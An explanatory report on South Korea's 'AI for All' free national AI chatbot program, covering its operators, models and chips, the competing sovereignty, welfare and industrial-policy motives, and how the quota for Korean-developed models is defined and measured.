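# AI sovereignty and guaranteed demand in South Korea's free national AI chatbot program

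## What is AI for All, and what does AI sovereignty mean?

AI for All (모두의 AI, also translated "AI for Everyone") is a South Korean government program that offers everyone in the country free use of AI chatbots running mainly on Korean models. The Ministry of Science and ICT runs it with the National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA). Three groups of private companies are building the services, led by the telephone companies SK Telecom and KT and by Kakao, which owns the country's main messenger app. The ministry confirmed on 2 December that the official launch is set for 15 December 2026, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

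The program's potential audience is South Korea's whole population, which Kim (2026) put at 51 million people in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. Kim wrote that no other country had attempted anything close. Some of the program's backers also present it as a step towards AI sovereignty, a phrase that can mean at least four things.

### What residents are promised

The basic offer is a free general-purpose chatbot, like ChatGPT, with no cap on use. An article on the government's website, *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* (Koh, 2026), contrasted this with foreign chatbots, whose free versions limit how much a person can ask. The ministry also promised an AI agent for public services, which would carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. For example, it might find a benefit for which someone qualifies and help them apply.

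Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon set out plans on 13 July 2026 for a chatbot and a public-service agent by the end of the year, followed by agent services for the whole population from 2027, as 정 (2026) reported in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*. He said everybody ought to learn to use AI, just as they learn to read the Korean alphabet and do arithmetic.

The agents now look likely to arrive more slowly than that. By late November the plan was to concentrate on the chatbot this year and connect specialised agents from 2027, according to *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026). NIPA's list for next year includes agents for booking high-speed train tickets and for guiding people to public benefits. *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (송, 2026) reports that Bae told the cabinet on 1 December that the service would add agent functions to an ordinary chatbot,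 but that the finished form might come only at the end of 2027. Users can therefore expect a chatbot with perhaps a few agent functions on 15 December.

Whether the service will stay free has also become less certain. At the same cabinet meeting, President Lee Jae Myung said that free provision was "not very desirable", because people treat what costs nothing as cheap goods. 최 (2026), in *李 “무료 반대”…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, reported that he suggested users might pay and get the money back, or the state might hand out coupons and let the companies compete for them. Lee worried that a steady operating subsidy would leave the companies no reason to work hard. He also suggested a "data dividend", a reward for people who help to improve the service by using it a lot. The Korea Herald reported the next day that Bae was still promising a free service. The service is thus due to launch free,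 but the president has openly asked for a different arrangement later.

### Models, tokens and chips

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that companies use to build chatbots and other services. Training adjusts numbers called parameters until the model predicts text well. SK Telecom's main model for the program, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters. Training is expensive, but a developer can then use the same model for a chatbot, a search tool or an agent.

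A model reads and writes text in tokens, each about a word or part of a word. It produces an answer one token at a time, adding each to the text so far before computing the next. Each token takes processor time and electricity, so the cost of offering "unlimited" use grows with the number of users and the length of their conversations. Most websites can serve another visitor for almost nothing, but a chatbot has to compute every reply anew. Agents typically need more tokens than chatbots because they work through a task in many steps. Within days of the program's announcement, *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions* (Nam, 2026) identified token costs as one of its main uncertainties.

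This work runs on GPUs, chips that perform many simple calculations at once. The program uses the B200, made by the American company Nvidia. A national service needs so many chips because a model like A.X K2 does not fit on one. If each parameter takes up one byte, a single copy of the model fills 688 gigabytes, and one B200 has less than 200 gigabytes of memory. Several chips must therefore work together to answer even one person.

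Some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights. Anyone with enough GPUs can download, run and adapt such an open-weight model. Users of a closed model send their text to computers that the developer controls or has authorised. This difference matters for sovereignty because the supplier of a closed model can raise its price or switch off access, while a developer has no practical way to take back weights that someone has already downloaded.

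### From tender to launch

The idea of "AI for All" predates the tender. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김, 2026), a set of Korea University slides on government AI funding, lists the 123 policy tasks that the Lee government adopted in September 2025. One task, on making South Korea the country that uses AI best, included groundwork for "AI for All" and support for developing independent Korean models. That support became a separate competition, the independent model project.

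The science ministry announced the chatbot program and opened the tender on 13 July 2026, with applications due by 11 August and two or three winners to be selected (Mahoning Matters, *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens*, 2026). The six applicants were SK Telecom, KT, Kakao and three smaller software firms, ESTsoft, Genon and MKD (서, *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*, 2026). Genon and MKD applied without partners.

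On 28 August the ministry chose the three big companies. It first judged the applicants on paper, looking at their models, their services and their plans for using GPUs. Applicants then gave presentations that included a video of a prototype. 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*, reported that the criteria for this second round included ease of use, safety and a strategy for winning users. That last criterion must have favoured companies that already reach most of the population, but outsiders can't check how much it counted because the ministry kept the scores and rankings secret at the applicants' request.

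The timetable slipped slightly. The July plan scheduled a beta test, a trial of an unfinished version, for late September. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reports that by 4 September the ministry was speaking of October. The closed beta began on 16 October, and as of 1 December only people connected with the services could take part. The launch has stayed within the original promise of "this year". That leaves only five months between the call for proposals and a service for the whole country, which partly explains why the agents are coming in stages.

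### The three operators

The three services will launch on the same day under the shared brand "AI for All", and each will also have its own name. *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (김, 2026) gives the names.

SK Telecom will use its telephone network to let users of its service, Adot All, get answers by calling a number or sending a text message, without installing an app. The company hopes this will suit older people. It is also working on a link to the government's online portal so that users can obtain 83 kinds of official certificate, 안 and 정 reported in August.

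KT, the other telephone company, plans to put its service, EeumCube, into places where people already look things up, namely the web portal Daum, its own internet television and partner sites for shopping and property. At a consortium meeting in October, the plan was for the first version to answer everyday questions on topics such as the weather, share prices and well-known people, according to *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (안, 2026).

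Kakao's service, Dr. TalkTalk, is a conversation with a cartoon character inside KakaoTalk, the company's messenger. Kakao eventually wants people to search, apply for public services, book and pay in the same chat window, and it plans a marketplace where other firms can offer their own agents.

The rules require the operators to use other companies' models as well as their own, with minimum shares for Korean models and a ceiling for foreign ones. As a result, the line-ups listed in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (Nam, 2026) overlap. SK Telecom will mainly run A.X K2, alongside models from the start-ups Upstage and Motif Technologies and from LG AI Research. KT uses its own Mi:dm K Pro 2.5 and models from Upstage and Motif. Kakao combines its Kanana models with LG's. The three services therefore rely on at least six Korean developers, three of which do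 not lead a consortium.

Naver, which runs the country's largest mobile platform and has its own foundation model, HyperCLOVA X, considered applying but decided against it. Nam reported that the tight schedule and the requirement to use other companies' models made the likely return look small compared with the investment. Naver already offers free AI services, so the program will have at least one domestic rival from the first day.

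### Four senses of AI sovereignty

AI sovereignty is, broadly, a country's ability to build, run and control the AI it relies on without needing the consent of foreign firms or governments. A country can have some of these abilities without the others.

The most familiar meaning of AI sovereignty is owning the models. A Korean developer holds the parameters, can change them freely, and knows how to train the next version. Ownership is a matter of degree, because a developer can borrow data, methods or ready-made parts from abroad. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver, a Korean company, from the independent model project. Nam reported that the reason was doubt about the "data independence" of Naver's model, HyperCLOVA X, not about its technical quality. A definition of a "Korean model" therefore has to specify how much of the model must come from Korea.

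Control over data is a separate matter, covering where the data is stored, whose courts can demand it and who may train new models on it. A national chatbot collects conversations, and an agent that fetches certificates or uses medical histories (SK Telecom plans both) handles much more sensitive material. An unnamed industry source told 최 and 윤 that "data sovereignty" would set the program apart from global services. President Lee's interest in heavy users has to do with training, because the more people use Korean services, the more data Korean developers may have to train on. The two concerns can conflict, since a rule that keeps conversations strictly private also stops developers from using them.

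AI sovereignty can also extend to hardware. Full control of hardware would mean that Korea could obtain enough chips for its AI services whatever a foreign government decided. This is much harder than training a model, and few countries could claim it. At launch, the program's government-supplied chips come from Nvidia, which needs the US government's permission for some of its exports. The program has some link to a domestic alternative through two Korean AI chip designers, Rebellions in the KT consortium and FuriosaAI in the Kakao consortium.

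The fourth sense is continuity, the ability to keep a service running if a foreign supplier withdraws. Korean officials have described this sense more concretely than the others. Koh mentioned the risk that foreign technology companies might raise their fees or end a service. Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, similarly argued in July that a country that leaves the whole basis of its AI to others is helpless if supply stops, prices rise or the other side changes its policy. 최 (2026) reported his remarks in *靑 김용범 “모두의 AI로 인공지능 주권 확보…시장 돌면 정부는 퇴장”*. A price rise is a milder danger than a cut-off, but it could have much the same effect on a service that promises unlimited free use.

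Owning a model is separate from being able to keep a service running. If an operator downloaded a Chinese open-weight model and ran it on its own computers in Korea, the service would survive a break with the Chinese developer, and the conversations could stay in the country. But Korea would not own the model and would have to wait for someone else to produce a better one. If the operator instead ran a Korean model on computers rented from an American cloud company, Korea would own the model, but the American company could shut the service down until the operator found other machines. If Nvidia stopped selling GPUs to Korea, those already installed there would keep working for years, and operators would run into trouble only when they needed more or had to replace old ones.

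## Did the government say the program was about sovereignty, or did the press?

Both the government and the press did, in different words. The science ministry presented AI for All mainly as a way to give everyone equal access to AI. The strongest official warning about relying on foreign AI came from the president's office, eight days after the tender opened. One outlet described the program as a way to depend less on both American and Chinese AI, but quoted no official saying so.

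### What officials said, and when

The case for self-reliance is older than the program. In June 2025, weeks after President Lee took office, Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung, speaking about AI in general, told reporters that Korea had to develop crucial technologies itself "without becoming subordinate, regardless of the cost", according to Asia Business Daily's *Vice Minister Ryu Jemyung Stresses "National AI Self-Reliance"*. When the government drew up its policy tasks that September, it put the groundwork for AI for All in the same task as support for independent Korean models, as 김's slides show. The "AI basic society", the government's name for a country in which everyone can use AI, was a separate task. Putting AI for All and independent models together is only weak evidence of a sovereignty motive, because their shared task also covers start-ups, training and regional industry.

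At a briefing on 12 December 2025, Lee asked whether the goal was AI that everyone could benefit from or "sovereign AI itself". Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that the ministry would develop a sovereign model and use it to provide services that people would notice in their daily lives, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Science and ICT Presents Work Plan to Presidential Office*. Although they were discussing the independent model project rather than a free chatbot for everyone, Bae described public access as something to build on top of a Korean model, which is roughly how AI for All works.

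At the same briefing, Lee said that AI would soon matter as much to everyday thinking as arithmetic, a comparison that Bae used when he announced the program in July. Bae also warned at the briefing that unrestricted access for everyone would cost too much, and proposed starting with university students and vulnerable groups, but seven months later he promised unrestricted access for all. More money may partly explain the change. *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the government was paying for its AI plans out of a tax windfall from the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix.

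The aims stayed separate on paper. *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), the February 2026 action plan of the presidential committee on AI strategy, named twelve areas of work, including "securing AI models" and "AI basic society".

By May, Bae was describing AI for All as a matter of fairness. He told a news conference that AI would raise productivity but might also destroy jobs and concentrate wealth, and that the program would "create equal opportunities for everyone", Mahoning Matters reported. He compared it to the calculators and computers that had become basic tools in earlier decades. The Next Web noted that Samsung's union was then preparing to strike over how the company should share its AI profits, so who would gain from the AI boom was a current political issue in Korea when Bae spoke.

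The ministry kept to this theme when it opened the tender on 13 July. Officials said they wanted to stop inequality from widening as AI became more important in schools, jobs and public services. In a government survey they cited, 31.9% of people it classed as digitally vulnerable, such as older and poorer residents, had used an AI service, compared with 59.4% of the general public. *연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수* (정, 2026) likewise gave the purpose as narrowing the gap in AI use. *South Korea unveils plan for free, unlimited homegrown AI chatbot service* (2026), a summary of the ministry's statement by the regulatory news service MLex, covers the free chatbot, the public-service agent and the timetable, but does not mention a wish to depend less on foreign AI.

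The government did raise that worry elsewhere. Koh's article on the government website mentioned that foreign companies might raise their fees or end a service. TechRadar's *Other governments will be watching this closely* (2026) also credited the government with the argument that people who rely on free versions of foreign chatbots are vulnerable to usage limits and price rises. This is closer to consumer protection than to national security, because the people at risk are those who use ChatGPT for free and might one day have to pay.

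Bae has mostly talked about foreign AI as competition. On 20 July he said that Korean services would have to be "even better" to win over people who already paid for foreign ones. When the three operators met to start work on 4 September, he told them the program would fail unless it offered something clearly different from foreign AI, as 안 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패"*. By late November he had tried the service and thought it could compete "to some degree" with American ones, according to 안 (2026) in *'모두의 AI' 써본 배경훈 "美 AI 서비스와 경쟁할 수 있겠다"*. These remarks don't settle much about sovereignty. They suggest that Bae wanted more than wider use of AI, since a minister with only that goal would have less reason to worry about whether people left ChatGPT, but any government that wants its own companies to grow also tries to compete with foreign products.

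### The policy chief's post

Kim Yong-beom, the president's policy chief, was much more direct. In a Facebook post on 21 July titled "In the AI era, the state organises the market", he gave the warning mentioned earlier about a cut in supply, a price rise or a change of policy abroad. He added that the United States and China already treated their own AI as a matter of security. Kim, one of the most senior people in the president's office, was making an argument about sovereignty, though he did not call it that.

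However, most of the post is about markets. Kim argued that a market for AI existed but was locked, because companies were waiting for guaranteed demand before they invested and nobody would move first. He thought the state should help them start and then withdraw. A hospital, for example, may not want to be the first to adopt an untried AI service. Kim wanted the state to take on that risk in public services, which would produce working examples, data and trust for private firms to build on. He also expected free Korean services to draw users to Korean platforms, so that demand and data would build up there.

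Kim also made a welfare argument in the post, writing that if narrowing the gap between people who use AI and people who don't is worth more than it costs, the spending is justified even if the market never supports itself. Financial News' *The state should open the AI market and then step back* (2026) quoted him in its headline as calling access to AI a basic right.

Kim distinguished his approach from China's. He wrote that the Chinese state invests heavily, quickly creates demand by giving the whole population large amounts of free use, and removes regulations all at once. He objected that this leads to state ownership and control. But AI for All could also fairly be described as giving the whole population free use to create demand. Korea's approach would differ in that private companies own the services and the state has promised to withdraw, though it has not yet done so.

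Recent events may have made his warning more persuasive. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models from the American company Anthropic. 김 (2026) recounted in *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* that South Korea's internet security agency and several Korean chip and telecom companies lost access overnight. The controls ended after 18 days, about two weeks before the tender opened. 김 concluded that Washington could close off the best models at any time, even to an ally. Kim Yong-beom's phrase about the other side changing its policy fits this episode well, though the papers that reported his post didn't quote him mentioning it. The episode can't have prompted the program, because AI for All had been on the government's task list since the previous September.

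### How the coverage described it

Journalists wrote some of the most quoted statements of motive themselves. The news agency AFP opened its report of 21 July, *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026), by saying in its own words that Seoul was "seeking to reduce reliance on foreign platforms". The ministry spokesperson in the story described only what the government planned to launch and when. AFP had grounds for its description, because it also quoted Bae on persuading people to leave foreign services and Kim on building up demand for Korean ones. It described "AI sovereignty" as a concern for countries in general, and defined it as developing domestic models that serve a country's own security, privacy and business interests.

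The Korean press used the word "sovereignty" more freely. A day earlier, Kim and Han (2026), in *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too*, had called the program "a core strategy to secure domestic AI sovereignty". They were covering Bae's press conference but didn't attribute this description to him, and the remarks they quoted from him were about competing with foreign AI and strengthening Korean companies. They also wrote that the program would protect the public if foreign firms raised fees or restricted use. That reason probably does come from the government, since Koh and TechRadar give nearly the same one. On 21 July the Electronic Times, a technology newspaper, ran Kim Yong-beom's post under a headline about securing AI sovereignty, but in the passage it quoted on dependence, he wrote of an independent AI base.

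The Next Web went furthest, calling the requirement to use Korean models "a sovereign AI play disguised as a public service" and saying that Seoul was creating a guaranteed market for Korean developers while reducing dependence on American and Chinese providers. It quoted no official in support. "Guaranteed market" reasonably describes what the rules do, whatever anyone intended. "Disguised" is harder to defend, because Bae had told the president in December that public services would be based on a sovereign model, and Kim Yong-beom argued publicly on Facebook for an independent AI base.

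The Chinese part of the claim has the least support. Kim and Han also mentioned the United States and China as rivals for supremacy in AI, but they described the companies Korea wanted to rely on less only as "foreign Big Tech". Kim Yong-beom named the two countries as powers that were already securing their own AI. AFP mentioned OpenAI but not China, and TechRadar wrote of foreign platforms in general. Even The Next Web, when it listed the foreign services that Koreans use, named ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which are all American. The worry that officials described was therefore mainly about American chatbots, at least for the public's own use of AI.

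By September the foreign press had become more interested in free access than in sovereignty. The Korea Times' *Can AI be a public utility?* (2026) reports that The Wall Street Journal described the program as the first big attempt by a government to make generative AI a public utility. TechRadar wrote of "a basic piece of national infrastructure", although it also said that Korea wanted technological sovereignty. The Korea Times noted that Koreans themselves had mostly discussed the project's technology, cost and effect on the domestic AI industry.

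Henry Haggard, a visiting fellow at the Korea Economic Institute in Washington, tried to combine these views in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, which the institute published on 9 September. He called AI for All "the most ambitious industrial policy bet Seoul has made in a generation" and compared it to past presidents' bets on shipbuilding, chips and cars. If it worked, he wrote, Korea would join the United States and China among the few countries in control of their "AI destiny". He presented the two countries as examples for Korea to match rather than as suppliers it should stop relying on.

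Haggard's account of Lee's plans also makes it hard to see the program as a break with America. At a summit in San Francisco in July, Lee based his AI strategy on Korea's memory chips, on adopting AI faster than anyone else and on spreading its benefits. His office also used the summit to announce partnerships between American and Korean firms worth $950 billion over five years. A government that announces such deals may still want its own chatbot, but it isn't trying to do without American technology altogether.

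Haggard worried most about whether Korea could judge the effects of the AI it was about to hand out. He argued that a government can decide to provide free access, but the benefit to people depends on what AI does to their jobs and on how others use it to make decisions about them. The 2027 budget that the cabinet approved on 1 September would raise the science ministry's AI spending to 9.4 trillion won. About 0.16% of that, 15.2 billion won, would go to developing AI safety technology. Haggard wanted Korea to spend more on testing and to do it together with the United States. The institute distributes its material on behalf of a Korean state-funded think tank, so his praise for the program is less informative than this criticism.

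### Welfare, sovereignty or industrial policy?

More named officials have given the welfare explanation than any other, and the survey shows a large gap. But foreign chatbots already had free versions, so price can't be the only reason some people don't use chatbots. Many older people may not know how to use one, or may see no reason to. SK Telecom's plan to answer questions by telephone and text message would help them more than a higher usage limit would. Kim and Han also reported that the government meant to concentrate on about 21 million people who already use AI without paying. Giving these people a better free service wouldn't reach those who don't use AI.

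If the program's main purpose were to help people deal with the state, the public-service agent would also matter more than the chatbot. TechRadar quoted John Park, an engineer at an American start-up that builds agents, who thought it irrational to pay for an unlimited chatbot to rival ChatGPT when the technology changes so fast. He would have put AI into call centres, benefit applications and tax help. Bae said in July that connecting the public-service agents was his first priority, but the chatbot will come first and most of the agents will follow in 2027. A tight schedule could explain this order as well as a hidden motive could.

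The evidence for a sovereignty motive is mainly Kim Yong-beom's post, Bae's answer in December and the warnings about foreign companies raising prices or limiting use. This shows that the press didn't invent the motive, but not that it was the main one. The ministry that writes the rules led with inequality, and Kim wrote much more in his post about opening a market than about the danger of a cut-off.

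Pranab Baruah, an expert on AI policy, told The Korea Times that the program "is essentially an industrial policy", pointing to the minimum shares that the rules reserve for Korean models. Kim's hope that free services would bring demand and data to Korean platforms supports this view, as does Bae's promise to make the domestic industry more competitive. According to TechRadar, the ministry expects the operators to find ways to earn money, and gave using data from people's prompts as an example. Such data would be valuable to a company trying to improve its models, and collecting it from people who want help with a benefit claim suggests that their welfare isn't the program's only aim.

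The three aims can support one another. A Korean model that works well enough for the public would give residents free help, its developer experience and users, and the country something to fall back on. Kim compared the commercial and social justifications to two legs, with one keeping the program upright if the other wobbles. Having several justifications makes the policy more resilient, but it also makes failure harder to recognise. The government can say that access was worth paying for if the companies never manage without subsidies, or point to the growth of Korean AI if few poor or elderly people use the service.

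The aims conflict in some decisions, though. A resident who only wants good free help should get whichever model works best, even if it is American. If the state withdraws once the companies are established, as Kim promised, it can't guarantee that access will stay free, because that will be up to the companies. Lee's doubts about free provision on 1 December reflected this tension, because he worried that subsidies would make the companies lazy, which is a concern about industry.

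### What a pure access program would look like

Seoul's city government has run a small experiment aimed mainly at access. In June 2026 it announced Seoul Learn AI, which gives 1,000 members of its Seoul Learn education program free use of nine paid AI services for up to nine months, as Lee (2026) reported in *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools*. Members can be high school students or older. Each gets credits worth about 21,000 won (14 dollars) a month, and must complete AI ethics training and take an AI skills test every three months. The services include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini from the United States, Mistral from France, Qwen from China and Upstage from Korea. The city let learners choose among them and reserved no share for Upstage.

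The national government could in principle have done the same, and the idea was already public. Two days before the tender opened, the news agency Newspim ran a column headed *AI 격차 해법은 구독료 지원이 아니라 공공 지능 인프라다* (2026), roughly "the answer to the AI gap is public intelligence infrastructure, not subscription subsidies".

Cost is one innocent reason to decide against subscriptions. Credits of 21,000 won a month for 51 million people would cost almost 13 trillion won a year, well above the 9.4 trillion won that the science ministry plans to spend on all its AI work in 2027. If only half the population signed up, the cost would still be about 6.4 trillion won. The government could surely get a discount for buying in bulk, but a scheme that is cheap for 1,000 students would still be expensive for the whole country.

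The lack of foreign subscriptions proves little by itself. The quota is better evidence, because the ministry required the operators to use Korean models for most of the service. It could have lent them the same GPUs, demanded the same free service and let them run any models, including American or Chinese open-weight models that are free to download. That would have kept the expense down and probably served users at least as well. Free access doesn't need a quota, so the government must have wanted something else as well.

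The quota also does more than protect Korea from being cut off, which a foreign open-weight model running in the country would do too. By insisting on models that Koreans developed, the ministry was aiming either at ownership, which is a stronger form of sovereignty, or at helping the companies that make them. The requirement that each operator give a minimum share to models from other Korean companies favours the second explanation. One good Korean model would be enough for the country to own its AI, and a second would be a sensible reserve. Spreading use among competing developers looks more like an attempt to sustain a whole industry.

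Lee's coupon idea would move the national program closer to Seoul's scheme. If residents could spend the coupons on ChatGPT, the government would clearly be putting access ahead of its other aims. If the coupons only worked with Korean services, the state would still be steering demand to Korean companies, but users would have more of them to choose from.

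## Which models count as Korean, and how much must operators use them?

At least 50% of each AI for All service must come from Korean models that meet the standard of the independent model project, the government's separate competition to build foundation models. Korean models made by other companies must make up at least 30%, and foreign models no more than 20%. 서 gave all three figures in August, when the six applications came in. It is less clear what the percentages measure, or how much of a model has to come from Korea.

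### How the limits fit together

The tender guide set an 80% minimum for Korean models and allowed foreign ones only to the "necessary minimum", in areas where no Korean model could replace them, 박 (2026) reported in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*. Applicants also scored higher the more they planned to use Korean models, which gave them a reason to keep foreign models well under the 20% ceiling. Some English-language coverage mentioned only the 50% minimum. The Next Web, for example, wrote that at least half had to use domestic models, so a reader might conclude that ChatGPT could supply the other half.

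The ministry and NIPA explained the rules to prospective applicants in Seoul on 21 July. Operators could use foreign models for functions such as very difficult reasoning or multimodal work (handling images or sound as well as text), according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯*. The 30% minimum was meant to diversify the Korean AI industry.

The 50% and 30% minimums can overlap. Lee Jong-geun, a ministry official at the briefing, pointed out that the 50% rule did not say "own model". A company with no model could therefore apply, run its service on other companies' qualifying models and meet both minimums. It could pay to use a developer's hosted model over the internet, download an open model, or negotiate permission to use a closed one. Nam later wrote that operators had to use both their own models and other companies'. All three operators plan to do so, but by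 Lee Jong-geun's account only the use of other companies' models is compulsory.

Suppose a service handles 100 units of use in a day, leaving aside for now what a unit is. An operator whose own model meets the standard must give at least 30 units to other Korean companies' models. Its own model can handle the remaining 70 if it uses no foreign model, or 50 if it gives 20 to a foreign model.

| Operator's situation | Own model | Other companies' Korean models | Foreign models |
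|---|---|---|---|
| Own model meets the standard, no foreign use | up to 70 | at least 30 | 0 |
| Own model meets the standard, maximum foreign use | up to 50 | at least 30 | 20 |
| Own model fails the standard, no foreign use | up to 50 | at least 50 | 0 |
| Own model fails the standard, maximum foreign use | up to 30 | at least 50 | 20 |
| No model of its own, maximum foreign use | 0 | 80 | 20 |

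An operator that wants to promote its own model has little reason to use foreign ones, because every unit it gives them comes out of its own share. For example, once SK Telecom is down to the 30-unit minimum for other Korean companies, it can use an American model only in place of its own A.X K2, not Upstage's model. Failing the independence standard is also a disadvantage, because the operator then has to give other Korean companies 20 more units.

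The rows for a model that fails the standard assume that the ministry would still count it as Korean towards the 80% minimum. The published descriptions suggest this, because they apply the standard to the 50% minimum and describe the other models simply as Korean. If so, an operator could give 50 units to a model trained entirely in Korea, 30 to another Korean company's model adapted from a foreign one, and 20 to a foreign model. The operator could then truthfully report 80% Korean use, although half of the service would depend on parameters first trained abroad.

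### Models or tokens?

Reports disagree about what the percentages measure. Nam wrote in July that half of the "models used" had to be domestic, but that 30% of "model usage" had to go to other companies' models. In August, 서 described the 50% minimum as a share of the models applied in the service. At the July briefing, Lee Jong-geun said the ministry was considering measuring each model's share by output tokens, the tokens a model writes rather than reads. This is the clearest official indication that the quota is based on usage, but the ministry has not publicly settled on a method.

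Demand for Korean models is guaranteed only if the ministry measures how much operators use them. A quota based on the number of models would hardly constrain anyone. SK Telecom has announced four models, three of them (75%) from other companies, so it could meet the 30% minimum for other companies' models without sending those three a single question. An operator with four Korean models and one foreign one would be 80% Korean by number, even if it sent nine out of ten questions to the foreign model.

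Counting output tokens would solve that problem but could make the ceiling much tighter than it sounds. Models write much more when answering difficult questions than simple ones, and difficult reasoning is one of the uses for which the ministry tolerates foreign models. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 500 tokens, the average that Nam assumed when estimating the program's capacity, and a difficult one takes 5,000. If an operator sent one question in 41 to a foreign model, that model would produce 5,000 of every 25,000 tokens and use up the whole 20% allowance. The effect would also depend on whether the ministry counted the text a model generates while reasoning, which users often don't see.

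For the same reason, the minimum for other companies' models could be easier to meet than it sounds. An operator might send long jobs, such as drafting documents, to other companies' models and keep the short questions for its own. If a draft takes 2,000 tokens and an ordinary answer 500, sending one request in ten would be enough to reach 30% of tokens. The other developers would get their share even though most people would rarely use their models.

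Developers also split text into tokens differently. SK Telecom said that its earlier model A.X 4.0 processed Korean input 33% more efficiently than OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Gülen (2025) reported in *South Korea funds LG Exaone 4.0, SKT A.X for AI sovereignty*. If the same holds for output, a model designed for Korean needs fewer tokens to give the same answer, so that answer counts for less towards the quota. The ministry could avoid this by counting requests or characters, though if it counted requests, a one-line weather forecast would count as much as a ten-page report.

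The period over which the quota is measured also matters. An operator that had to meet it every day would need to watch its use of foreign models constantly, while one that had to meet it over a year could use them heavily at launch and make up the difference with Korean models later.

### What "from scratch" means

The independence standard centres on training a model "from scratch", which means that the developer starts with random parameters and does all the training itself. It is much cheaper to download an open-weight model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means adjusting it with more data. SK Telecom, for example, built A.X 4.0 on Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such a model can be very good at Korean and belong to a Korean company but still not meet the project's independence standard.

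Using another developer's published design is different from using its parameters. Papers describe the structure of many models, and a company can build a model with a similar structure but train every parameter itself. To do that, it has to gather data, run thousands of chips for weeks and fix whatever goes wrong. The rule matters for sovereignty because that experience helps the company make the next version itself.

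Deciding whether a model counts as Korean is harder when it has several parts. In January 2026 the ministry rejected Naver Cloud's HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Sync because Naver had reused and fine-tuned some existing weights, according to Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*. The dispute concerned the model's encoder, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). In a multimodal model, an encoder turns an image or a recording into numbers that the rest of the model can use. This explanation is more specific than the doubts about "data independence" mentioned earlier, and it concerns parameters rather than data.

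There is a reasonable case for Naver, since an encoder is only one part of a model and reusing downloaded weights adds little risk that a foreign supplier will shut the service down. But a company that has never trained its own encoder may have to take the next one from abroad too, and the project was supposed to pay for developing that skill. The ministry's decision makes sense if the aim is ownership, but much less if it is only to keep services running.

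In one respect, the quota is stricter about foreign components than about foreign models. If no Korean model is good enough at interpreting pictures, an operator may use a wholly foreign one within the 20% allowance. But a Korean model with a foreign encoder may not count towards the 50%, even when it is only writing text. The ministry considered a more graded approach after January. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Unexpected Exit in First Evaluation* (2026) reported that the ministry was considering different standards and points for the from-scratch criterion in the next round.

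A model trained from scratch can still depend on foreign technology. Its developer can start with random parameters but train them on text generated by a foreign model, which would pass on some of that model's abilities without copying any of its weights. The developer can also do all the training on American chips.

It is also unclear who checks the models in AI for All. Asked whether models from companies eliminated from the independent model project could count, Lee Jong-geun said that elimination did not mean a model had failed the standard, and that a model could be recognised as Korean if its company judged that it currently met the criteria. This is sensible for companies eliminated for other reasons, but it seems to leave the initial judgment to the companies. An outside examination like the one Naver failed would be more convincing.

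Naver has since moved further from the standard. In July it announced that it was basing its HyperCLOVA X models on Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 Ultra models and adding its own data and training. This may well give Naver a better model for less money, but that model would presumably not count toward the 50% requirement, even though it would come from Korea's largest internet company.

### The independent model project so far

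The project began in 2025 with 15 applicants. The government reviewed their documents, invited ten to present and chose five, according to Inven Global's *Naver Cloud, UpStage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research*. The five were Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, the start-up Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to the games company NCSoft. Gülen put the budget at 530 billion won, about 390 million dollars. The government planned to review progress every six months and drop the weakest company until two remained. From 2027, those two would have a year to reach about 95% of the capability of the world's leading models.

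In the first review, on 15 January 2026, the ministry dropped two companies instead of the one it had expected to drop. NC AI's scores were too low, according to Venture Square's *Naver and NCsoft were eliminated in the first round*. Naver did well enough on the tests and failed only on independence. LG AI Research ranked first overall. The Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reported that the evaluation did not take Naver's own explanation into account, although the companies had ten days to object before the results became final.

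The ministry then invited another company to join and said the companies it had just eliminated could reapply. Within three days, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Kakao all said they weren't considering it. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) reported that many in the industry thought another attempt offered too little benefit for the risk. A second failure would have been especially embarrassing for a company that sells AI to other businesses.

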